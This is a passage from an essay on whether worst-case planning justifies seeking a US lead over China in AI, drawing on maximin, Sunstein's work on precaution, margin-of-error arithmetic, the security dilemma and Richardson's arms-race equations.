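As a general rule, maximin is hard to defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option is worth either 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and the other is worth either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This would be absurd if the bad circumstances had a 1 percent chance of occurring.

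The rule looks sensible in other cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. With option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the outcomes are, you should choose B.

John Rawls, whose theory of justice made maximin famous in philosophy, thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. He gave three conditions, and Gardiner added a fourth in *A core precautionary principle* (2006):

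- **No reliable probabilities.** The chooser cannot say how likely the outcomes are, or can only guess.
- **Little interest in further gains.** The chooser cares little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- **Unacceptable alternatives.** The options that maximin rules out could end in ways the chooser can hardly accept.
- **Realistic threats.** The chooser considers only credible outcomes.

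With Gardiner's addition, maximin becomes a version of planning for the worst plausible case, so his list is a fair test of premise 3.

An AI rivalry partly meets the condition on probabilities. Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such situations exist, arguing that a person's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices imply probabilities too, but that this doesn't make the numbers a good basis for policy. He also thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. More often, officials can give a range, such as between 1 and 5 percent, but nothing more precise.

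Most estimates of the gap between released American and Chinese models fall between three and nine months. Nobody has a comparable record for secret projects or sudden breakthroughs. Analysts still know something about these cases, because a project big enough to overtake the United States would probably need a lot of chips and electricity.

A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision, so not knowing the exact probability is a weak reason for ignoring probabilities altogether. In the example above, widening has a lower expected loss than holding only if the chance of a nine-month error is above 9.5 percent. If analysts can put that chance between 1 and 5 percent, the president can hold. If they put it between 10 and 20 percent, the president should widen. Sunstein calls this *breakeven analysis* and recommends it when the uncertainty has limits.

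The condition on further gains is the biggest problem for premise 3. In most debates about precaution, the cautious choice is to restrict or give up a new technology. Here the supposedly cautious choice is to build more of it faster, so the country gives up other things that governments care a great deal about, such as trade with China, time for safety testing and perhaps an agreement with Beijing.

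The condition also assumes that maximin guarantees an acceptable minimum, but a margin of superiority doesn't guarantee one. China could speed up, or an American company in a hurry could lose control of its own system. A defender might answer that no amount of trade makes up for domination by a hostile power. That may be right, but it would justify a margin only if the margin reliably prevented domination without risking something as bad.

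Whether the alternatives are unacceptable depends on premise 2. Permanent subjection to Beijing would be unacceptable, but a few months of using slightly worse models would not. A Chinese lead of a few months is realistic, because estimates based on released models could be wrong by that much. A secret lead of a year is much less realistic, given how far China trails in computing power.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called maximin a terrible idea for regulatory policy in general, though attractive in some conditions. He later concluded that it makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, neither promises hugely greater gains, and following the rule doesn't sacrifice too much. An AI rivalry doesn't clearly meet even the first of these requirements, because seeking a large lead also has very bad worst cases.

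A planner has options besides maximin and expected loss. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving worst cases more weight than other outcomes, but not all the weight. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, find that when threats are extremely uncertain, robust-satisficing is usually a better way to set defense budgets than maximizing expected utility. In robust-satisficing, the planner decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it across the widest range of errors.

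If the president in the example would not accept a loss above 30 units, the crash program would fail at once because its loss is 40. Holding would fail if the estimate were nine months too high, but widening would pass. This supports a moderate margin better than maximin does, though a president willing to lose 50 units would choose the crash program by the same method.

### Treating a small chance as a certainty

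The best-known statement of worst-case planning by a senior official comes from journalist Ron Suskind's book about the American response to the September 11 attacks. In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting in Kandahar between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. Suskind read his account of Cheney's response on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". Cheney added that the question wasn't about analysis or a preponderance of evidence.

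Cheney had a point about evidence, because a government that waits until a nuclear attack is more likely than not will wait too long. A government that minimizes expected loss will also act on a 1 percent chance when the possible loss is large enough, but it limits how much harm it will accept in doing so. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected loss is 10 units, so the government should accept up to about 10 units of harm to remove the danger, or somewhat more if it dislikes risk. A government that treats the catastrophe as certain would accept up to 1,000.

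The doctrine also leaves out the harm a response can do. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses Iraq as his example in a London Review of Books review of Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Some officials sincerely thought in 2003 that Saddam Hussein might have weapons of mass destruction, and very few of them would have put the chance as low as 1 percent, so Cheney's standard called for action. The invaders found no such weapons. Waldron counts among the results tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, a civil war, and an occupation so expensive that it left the United States unable to use force under the doctrine anywhere else.

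No government could apply the doctrine consistently. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not respond to every 1 percent threat as if it were certain. Sunstein's 2024 article explains that a society that spends heavily to remove each potentially catastrophic hazard of unknown probability may have nothing left for very bad hazards that have a 90 percent chance of happening. So officials have to pick which small chances to treat as certainties and give a reason for the choice. An official who wants a crash program because there is a 1 percent chance that China is secretly ahead should explain why a 1 percent chance of losing control of an American system doesn't deserve the same response.

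### How error becomes a margin

A planner who accepts some risk can calculate how large a lead the uncertainty requires. Let *L* be the estimated lead and let *σ* (sigma) be the standard deviation of the error, a measure of how widely errors spread. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that the United States is level or better is then

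Φ(*L*/*σ*),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. To be level or better with confidence *c*, the country needs an estimated lead of

*L* = *z* × *σ*,

where *z* is the point on the standard curve with a share *c* below it. For 95 percent confidence *z* is about 1.645, for 99 percent it is 2.326 and for 99.9 percent it is 3.090.

If *σ* is three months, the required leads are about 4.9, 7.0 and 9.3 months. An estimated lead of six months would give about 98 percent confidence. The three-month figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the spread of errors in estimates of China's best unreleased models.

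Certainty would require an infinite lead, because a normal curve never reaches zero. An official who insists on being sure ends up with a goal as open-ended as Sullivan's, even if the official started with a concern about error. Any finite margin leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

Raising the confidence level further also brings smaller and smaller gains. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes another 2.3 months and lowers the chance of being behind by 0.9 percentage points. Going on to 99.99 percent takes a further 1.9 months and lowers it by only 0.09 points. The section on how large a prudent margin can be compares such gains with their downsides.

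The required lead is proportional to *σ*, the spread of errors. If *σ* were six months instead of three, every figure would double, and 99.9 percent confidence would require a lead of 18.5 months. Intelligence that halved the spread would halve the required lead. A shared bias needs a separate correction, because more estimates of the same kind won't remove it. If American analysts consistently put the lead three months too high, the United States needs three more months at every level of confidence.

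The normal distribution is an optimistic assumption. Mistakes about a rival may be small most of the time but occasionally enormous, when a secret project or a breakthrough comes to light. Statisticians describe such errors with *fat-tailed* distributions. The table compares the normal distribution with one of these, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of three months.

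| Confidence of being level or better | Lead needed, normal errors | Lead needed, fat-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.9 months | 4.1 months |
| 99% | 7.0 months | 7.9 months |
| 99.9% | 9.3 months | 17.7 months |

The two distributions require similar leads at 95 percent confidence, but at 99.9 percent one requires almost twice the lead of the other. Analysts would need a long record of past errors to tell which distribution is right, and they have only a few years of estimates for frontier AI. So the more confidence a planner demands, the more the required lead depends on a guess about very rare errors.

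### How caution compounds

Planners can also arrive at an extreme case unintentionally by combining several cautious assumptions. Suppose an analyst assumes that China has smuggled in many more chips than anyone has detected, that one of its companies has a much better model than it has released, that its engineers have found a far more efficient training method, that its spies have stolen the latest American research, and that its army can use the resulting system immediately. Each assumption might have a one-in-ten chance of being true, which is high enough to take seriously. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five are true is one in 100,000. A planner who would have dismissed a one-in-100,000 threat may accept this scenario because each assumption sounded reasonable.

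The assumptions may not be independent. A government running a secret crash program would probably smuggle chips, hide its best model and step up its spying all at once. If the five assumptions always came true together, the chance of the whole case would be one in ten, the same as for each assumption. Analysts should therefore estimate the chance of the whole case instead of approving each assumption separately.

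Safety margins also compound as an estimate passes through a bureaucracy. Suppose an intelligence agency concludes that the United States needs a six-month lead and adds 20 percent to be safe. The Defense Department, the National Security Council staff and the president's advisers then each add 20 percent to the figure they receive. The requirement is now 12.4 months, slightly more than double the original estimate, though each office believes it has added only a modest margin.

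In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser found this pattern in American health regulation in the 1980s. To calculate the cancer risk from a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency made a long series of uncertain estimates, such as how much of it factories emitted, how many people breathed it, and how results from rats applied to humans. The agency tended to choose a high value for each. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst doubles each one, the final estimate is 32 times too high. Yet the agency's political leaders usually saw only the final estimate, without a range or a most likely value.

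Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report the range of estimates and the likelihood of each, and policymakers to base most decisions on the average, weighted by likelihood. If policymakers wanted extra protection against cancer, they could openly choose to spend more on it. The same division of work would suit estimates of Chinese AI. Analysts would describe the possible errors as accurately as they could, and the president would decide once how much protection to buy.

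Alain Enthoven, an economist who worked for McNamara at the Pentagon, said in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right* that many people thought it was safest to overestimate an enemy when in doubt. He had found that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had roughly equal numbers of troops, tanks and guns. He argued that NATO had not strengthened its conventional forces because people believed it was hopelessly outnumbered, although a fairly modest increase would have matched the other side. In his view, the exaggeration weakened NATO's defense and gave the Soviets more power to intimidate. An exaggerated estimate of Chinese AI could have similar effects if it led officials to see export controls or safety rules as pointless.

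### Worst cases on both sides

Sunstein's best-known objection to precaution is that there are usually risks on both sides of a decision. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejected strong versions of the principle that a government should regulate an activity even without proof that it is harmful, because such a principle "leads in no directions at all". Banning a drug may kill patients it would have cured, and allowing it may kill others through side effects. An official who has to avoid every serious risk therefore can't ban the drug, allow it, or do nothing.

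Seeking superiority in AI has worst cases of its own. China might fear that it is about to fall permanently behind and launch a preventive attack to stop the United States from becoming stronger. Or American developers might skip safety work to extend their lead and then lose control of a system. Someone who plans only for Chinese superiority assumes, often without saying so, that these dangers matter less.

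Adding loss of control to the earlier example turns maximin against the crash program it had favored. Suppose that loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm whoever was ahead, and that it has a 1 percent chance of happening if the United States holds its lead, 2 percent if it widens the lead and 5 percent if it starts a crash program. The worst outcomes are now losses of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,040, so a president following maximin would hold. This is a poor reason to reject the crash program, because it rests only on a worst outcome that is 40 units worse than under holding. The program also makes loss of control five times as likely, but probabilities don't affect the choice under maximin. They do when the president minimizes expected loss, which is about 18 for holding, 32 for widening and 90 for the crash program.

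These probabilities are invented too. If speed had no effect on the chance of losing control, the danger would give the president no reason to prefer one option over another. The section on a lead as time to make AI safe covers the evidence.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein wrongly assumes the harm from regulating a hazard and the harm from ignoring it are evenly balanced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his target a straw man and cites case studies in which the two harms were typically unequal. Worst cases can also differ in likelihood and in how easily people can recover from them. If Chinese superiority is more likely and harder to reverse than war or loss of control, caution favors a margin.

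Arguing from likelihood makes maximin harder to justify, because Rawls thought it reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities. A person who says that Chinese superiority is more likely than war is using probabilities, even if only rough ones, and can't then ignore how unlikely a secret Chinese lead of a year might be. A planner who weighs likelihoods on both sides is doing a rough version of expected-loss analysis.

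Such comparisons also easily go wrong if analysts exaggerate some dangers more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two chemicals, one twice as dangerous as the other. If regulators overstate the greater danger by a factor of two and the lesser by a factor of ten, the safer chemical will look two and a half times as dangerous as the other. Intelligence agencies whose job is to warn about China may add a different amount of caution to their estimates than the engineers who assess loss of control. A president comparing the two risks needs to know how much each group has added.

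Reversibility doesn't clearly favor superiority either. Deaths in a nuclear war would be irreversible, and a loss of control over AI could be permanent. Falling behind is sometimes reversible, as China's recovery from earlier technological weakness shows. It would be as hard to reverse only if the leader could use AI to disarm its rivals or to extend its lead faster than they could catch up. Future systems might make that possible, but people who predict this usually think those systems would also be the hardest to control.

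The reply shows that precaution can guide a decision when one choice is clearly riskier, but it doesn't show that forgoing superiority is the riskier choice. A small increase in the lead might add little risk of war or accident and still protect against likely errors. A crash program is harder to defend as a precaution because it would frighten China more and leave less time for testing.

Sunstein still thinks governments should take precautions. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2012), he wrote that "no one doubts that it makes sense to take precautions", and he set out to rebuild the principle, starting with catastrophic risks. His 2024 article concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. In an AI rivalry, those measures could include slowing down.

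### Whether a lead is like insurance

People often defend safety margins as a kind of insurance, and Gardiner uses buying insurance as an everyday case where his version of maximin seems right. Most homeowners are glad to have a fire policy even though few expect a fire.

Even so, a sensible insurance buyer pays extra to avoid risk but still considers how likely the loss is, rather than assuming the worst. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a homeowner who pays $200 to insure a $100,000 house that has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down. That premium is twice the expected loss of $100. Someone who treated the fire as certain would be willing to pay nearly $100,000.

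Insurance also works well because of three features that an AI lead mostly lacks. The first is that the buyer knows the premium in advance. A government seeking an AI lead knows only part of its premium. It can budget for chips and data centers, but it can't put a reliable price on lost trade, skipped safety tests or a greater chance of conflict.

A lead can prevent or limit a disaster but, unlike insurance, doesn't compensate the country afterward. The country avoids the whole loss if the error is smaller than the margin, but may have little protection if the error is larger. In the first version of the example, widening the lead to nine months reduced the harm from a secret Chinese project only from 300 units to 250.

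Insurance also assumes that buying the policy doesn't change the hazard. A homeowner's policy has little effect on whether the house burns, and insurers write their terms to keep it that way. This is the condition a safety margin most clearly fails, because China may speed up in response, which the next section covers. Sunstein makes a broader version of this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He considers precaution as a plea for regulatory insurance and replies that the comparison can't fully justify precaution, because there are risks on every side.

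Some defense spending resembles insurance more closely. Enthoven told American Heritage that in the early 1960s McNamara approved an extra factory for Minuteman nuclear missiles. The Pentagon expected never to use the factory, but wanted it ready in case the Soviet force turned out to be much larger than predicted. The factory cost much less than the missiles it could have built, and having it ready would have saved time in an emergency.

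A government could prepare power supplies, data center sites and emergency contracts so that AI developers could expand quickly if intelligence showed China was further ahead than expected. The cost would be easier to predict than that of a permanent race. China might still find such preparations threatening, though probably less so than a crash program already under way. Reserve capacity would help only if the warning came early enough to use it, so it would offer little protection against a breakthrough that gave China a decisive advantage within weeks.

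## When both sides plan for the worst

Chinese planners face the same uncertainty as American ones, and falling behind permanently would look just as catastrophic to them. If the first three premises justify a margin of superiority for the United States, they also justify one for China.

### Two margins that cannot coexist

Suppose each country wants to be 95 percent sure that it is at least level with the other, and its estimates have a three-month spread of errors, as in the previous section's example. Each then wants to be 4.9 months ahead by its own estimate. The two desired leads add up to 9.8 months, but the true leads always add up to zero, because if one country is six months ahead, the other is six months behind.

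Both countries can be content only if their errors in their own favor total at least 9.8 months. If neither is actually ahead, each has to overrate itself by at least 4.9 months. Each error has a 5 percent chance, so the chance of both is one in 400 if the errors are independent. If one country is actually ahead, the chance is even lower.

It would also be dangerous if both sides were content with their position. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that two states could go to war because each believed it had a good chance of winning.

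A defender of the margin could reply that the argument is advice to Washington, and that a rule can serve one country even if two countries can't both succeed by following it. With an estimated lead of six months, the United States already has the 4.9-month margin, while China would have to gain almost eleven months to get the same margin. The conflict between the two margins therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that an American margin can last only if China cannot overturn it or is willing to go without its own.

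Better information would ease the conflict. If each country cut its spread of errors to one month, each would want a lead of only 1.6 months, and the two desired leads would add up to 3.3 months. The countries still couldn't both have the lead they wanted, but the gap would be small enough that either might accept it.

### The security dilemma

Thomas Hobbes described this problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where he imagined people living without a government to protect them. Because they distrust one another, the most reasonable way for each person to be safe is what Hobbes called "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or trickery until nobody is strong enough to be dangerous. Hobbes thought that only a few people love conquest, but that those who would gladly live within modest limits could not survive for long by only defending themselves. Since nobody can be sure who the few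 are, even peaceful people end up trying to conquer others.

The political scientist John Herz gave the *security dilemma* its modern name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to be safe make another less safe, whatever either intends. In Herz's account, groups with no authority above them gather power to protect themselves. This makes other groups less secure and compels them "to prepare for the worst", so they gather power too.

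The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time and called it Hobbesian fear. In his account, leaders feel their own fear of a rival vividly but cannot feel the rival's fear of them. They know they mean no harm and assume the rival knows it too. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this mutual suspicion.

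In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) was more hopeful because he thought the dilemma was severe in some circumstances and mild in others. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade.

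Leaders make the dilemma worse when they don't understand it. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty threatened only armed aggressors. He said that any nation that felt threatened should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection was proof of Soviet guilt. Jervis points out that leaders who think this way see money as the only cost of building up arms and believe that when in doubt they can "play it safe" by building more.

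A British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan contains a different mistake. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would. An official who compares an American lead in AI with a Chinese one, but doesn't consider restraint on both sides, leaves out the same case.

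### Telling a frightened rival from an aggressive one

Jervis called this process the *spiral model*. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) summarizes it as an account of how states that seek only security can fuel competition and strain their relations. The result is an *arms spiral*, in which each side's build-up prompts the other's and neither ends up more secure. A state in a spiral should reassure its rival.

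Jervis contrasted this with a *deterrence model*, in which the rival wants to expand and sees restraint as weakness. A state facing such a rival should show strength, because concessions only invite further demands. In the 1930s, British leaders who had learned from the First World War to fear needless conflict treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe".

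Worst-case planners choose between these models before they look at any evidence. The most dangerous rival is an aggressive one, so a planner who assumes the worst always adopts the deterrence model. This protects the country against a Hitler, but makes an enemy of a rival that was only frightened. A planner who takes both errors seriously can use the breakeven method from the previous section. Suppose restraint toward an aggressor would do 100 units of harm, and seeking a margin against a frightened rival would do 50. Seeking the margin then has the lower expected loss only if the probability that the rival is an aggressor is above one in three.

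To estimate that chance, planners need evidence that fits one model better than the other. A frightened state and an aggressive one may both arm when their opponent does, so a rival's build-up is not enough. Its response to restraint is more informative, because a frightened state should slow down when its opponent holds back, while an aggressive one should press its advantage.

Planners can test this at low risk by taking small, reversible steps. Jervis recommends dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before much is at stake. Inspection also helps by relieving immediate worries and warning of later dangers, though even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful.

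The size and type of a build-up also give clues about a state's intentions. In January 1939, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it could want more arms. He was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others, and so how much defense a rival thinks it needs.

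Game theorists make a similar distinction between the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters most want to catch a stag together, and each chases a hare only for fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player most wants to exploit the other's cooperation. Frightened states are in a Stag Hunt, and reassurance may be enough to get them to cooperate. States that would rather win alone are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they need repeated dealings in which cheating has consequences. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin thinks the United States and China are closer to a Stag Hunt in commerce and a Prisoner's Dilemma in national security, with many rounds of both. He spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he has experience of both countries and may favor trade between them.

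### Whether AI favors the defender

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether defending is easier than attacking. The other is whether a state's defensive preparations look different from preparations to attack. Together they give four situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and both sides have reason to strike first | The dilemma exists, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
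| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can recognize each other and get warning of an attack | Both sides can be secure without alarming each other |

Analysts disagree about which side AI will help. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that it could help attackers invent biological weapons, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense so good that a rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do these things. Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that many of China's nuclear systems are neither networked nor easy to disrupt with cyberattacks.

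Jervis thought that nuclear deterrence had much the same effect as an advantage for defenders, because an attacker could not escape destruction. As long as that holds, China can trail in AI without being at America's mercy, and so could America if China led. But leaders act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

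AI does badly on the other variable because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. Engineers can use a model that finds software flaws to repair their own systems or to break into someone else's, and a data center that trains models for hospitals can train them for an army. Neither government can prove by what it builds that it only wants to defend itself. Some work is more clearly defensive, such as repairing software or screening orders for dangerous DNA. Rendall and colleagues also favor sharing solutions to safety problems, as the United States did in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But a lead in frontier models is useful for attack as well as defense, so seeking one puts both countries in the top row of the table.

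Which column they are in depends on how much harm a state would suffer by being behind (premise 2). A country that would still be safe *D* months behind needs an estimated lead of only 4.9 − *D* months to be 95 percent sure of its safety. If *D* is at least 4.9 for both countries, both can be confident at parity and their wishes no longer conflict. At the present gap of about six months, China could be that confident only if it would still be safe 10.9 months behind. Each country can raise its own *D* by protecting its computer networks and nuclear forces, which should alarm the other much less than trying to pull ahead.

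Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the idea that the balance between attack and defense matters this much. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, better defenses would not end the competition in AI, but they could still affect how strongly each country reacts to the other, which determines whether a build-up levels off.

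### How reactions add up

Suppose two countries each aim at a level of AI effort equal to a fixed amount *m* plus a share *r* of the other's level. The level could stand for spending or computing power. If *m* is 10 and *r* is 0.8, and both start from nothing, each first builds 10. Each then sees the other at 10 and goes to 18, then to 24.4, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. They stop when the level *L* satisfies *L* = *m* + *rL*, which gives

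*L* = *m*/(1 − *r*).

With these numbers, both settle at 50. If *r* is 0.9, they settle at 100. If *r* is 1, each adds 10 in every round and they never settle.

Jervis explains why *r* might be below 1. When defenders have the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival just added. The rival's next increase is smaller again, and the exchange dies out. When attackers have the advantage, states have to match or exceed each other's increases.

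The table shows what happens when country A, country B or both become more cautious.

| Policy | A's level | B's level | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aim at 10 plus 80% of the other's level | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both aim at 20 plus 80% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A aims at 20 plus 80%, B at 10 plus 80% | 77.8 | 72.2 | 5.6 |
| A insists on being 10 ahead, B aims at 10 plus 80% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Both insist on being 10 ahead | No resting point | No resting point | None that lasts |

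If both countries double the fixed amount, both levels double and neither country's position changes. If only A doubles it, A gains a lead of 5.6, a little over half of what it added.

A state that insists on a margin of superiority has an *r* of 1, because it aims at its rival's full level plus the margin. It can achieve that margin if the rival reacts less strongly. In the fourth row, A has the lead it wanted, so premise 4 holds. But A's level is now 100 and B's is 90, up from 50 each when they were equal. Judging premise 5 means counting the danger from both increases as well as A's spending. If B insists on a margin too, the build-up continues until one of them runs out of money or changes its mind.

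### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, developed a more general model of this kind. He described how two countries' levels of arms, *x* and *y*, change over time *t*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

- *k* and *l* are the strength of each country's reaction to the other's arms.
- *α* and *β* are fatigue, meaning how strongly the burden of its existing arms holds a country back.
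- *g* and *h* are grievances and ambitions, which lead a country to arm whatever the other has.

The levels stop changing when both equations equal zero. Solving them together gives

*x* = (*βg* + *kh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*) and *y* = (*αh* + *lg*)/(*αβ* − *kl*).

The countries settle at these levels if fatigue outweighs reaction (*αβ* > *kl*). If *kl* is larger and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit. The earlier example is the special case in which both fatigue terms are 1, both reaction terms are *r*, and both grievance terms are *m*.

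Worst-case planning can change each of these terms. If planners add a fixed allowance for secret projects, they raise *g*. Both countries end up with more, but the build-up still levels off. If planners instead assume that the rival has a percentage more than they can see, they raise *k*, which can remove the resting point. In the example with *r* at 0.8, this happens if both countries overestimate each other by 25 percent, because 0.8 × 1.25 is 1. Two of the 20 percent allowances that successive offices added in the previous section compound to 44 percent, more than the 25 percent needed.

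Planners lower *α* when they think defeat would be so terrible that expense hardly matters. If fatigue falls from 1 to 0.8 in both countries, there is again no resting point. When reactions are already strong, a modest exaggeration or disregard for cost can therefore turn a limited competition into an unlimited one.

Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, and he did not regard them as laws that bind governments. Jervis believed that the theory fitted Europe before 1914 well. The next section covers how well it matches the historical record.

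AI differs from the arms Richardson had in mind because private companies build most of it, largely to make money. By the broad count in an earlier section, China invests about a quarter as much in AI as the United States, so most American spending cannot be a response to China even if Americans match Chinese spending dollar for dollar. Graylin reports that Chinese developers also compete with each other far more than they coordinate against the United States. So the *g* and *h* terms are probably large, and total spending is a poor place to look for a spiral. Export controls, subsidies and safety rules are better places to look, because governments choose them and often cite the rival as the reason.

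### Chip controls and China's response

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration acted partly because it believed that whichever country first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would gain irreversible dominance. The administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024.

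China responded with export controls of its own and tried to rely less on imports. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. In May 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry. Graylin argues that the American controls limited Chinese chipmakers in the short term but clearly sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, which he says are one or two generations behind the best Western products.

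Beijing had set out to end its dependence on foreign chips well before 2022, so only part of the Chinese effort in this apparent spiral can be a reaction. Graylin also claims that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls grew stricter. Most later estimates put the gap at six or seven months, so his figures are weak evidence that the controls failed. He concedes that in a war, controls might give the United States time to adapt, coordinate with allies and strengthen its forces.

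Washington came close to running the test of restraint described above when it licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to Graylin, the Chinese government then made its companies get approval before buying the chips, and remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Nvidia had not sold any. The episode counts somewhat against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, because a government determined to get there first would presumably want every good chip it could get. But a government that expected Washington to cut it off again might refuse the chips to protect its own manufacturers, whether it wanted security or conquest. The episode also doesn't show that China would slow down if the United States did.

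Chinese leaders also use the language of worst-case planning. In May 2023, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's National Security Commission to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", and at the same meeting the commission called for better management of security risks from AI. Two months earlier, Xi had accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. In May 2025, the Chinese government made a similar charge against anti-China forces in the West in a white paper on national security.

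China can prepare for the worst without seeking a lead in AI, by making itself harder to hurt. It can, for example, store grain and produce its own chips. Jervis argues that such resilience can ease the security dilemma, because a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to react to every sign of danger. American analysts may still find these preparations alarming, since a government planning to attack Taiwan would also want to be able to withstand sanctions. Chinese self-reliance, like AI, is therefore hard to classify as defensive or offensive.

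Fear can also spread between the two countries through their safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that when each country drops its safeguards to avoid losing, both become more vulnerable. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's opening line declared a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is one person's account, but the spiral model predicts this reaction.

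### Whether China would race anyway

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by what it said and did in public. Neither country had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they think China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. They therefore want Washington to work on safety, both alone and with Beijing, and to avoid provoking a contest.

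Transformer's account of Chinese policy supports the same conclusion. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would require.

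Transformer's writer co-wrote a paper on the race narrative that Rendall and colleagues cite several times, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Public documents are also weak evidence about secret plans, as anyone who accepts premise 1 will point out.

Others think that China would press on whatever Washington did. Vice President JD Vance has worried that if America paused to work on safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Arbel and Tokson report. There is some evidence for the view that China would press on regardless. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. In its October 2025 proposals for the Five-Year Plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Chinese companies also have the same commercial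 reasons as American ones to improve their models.

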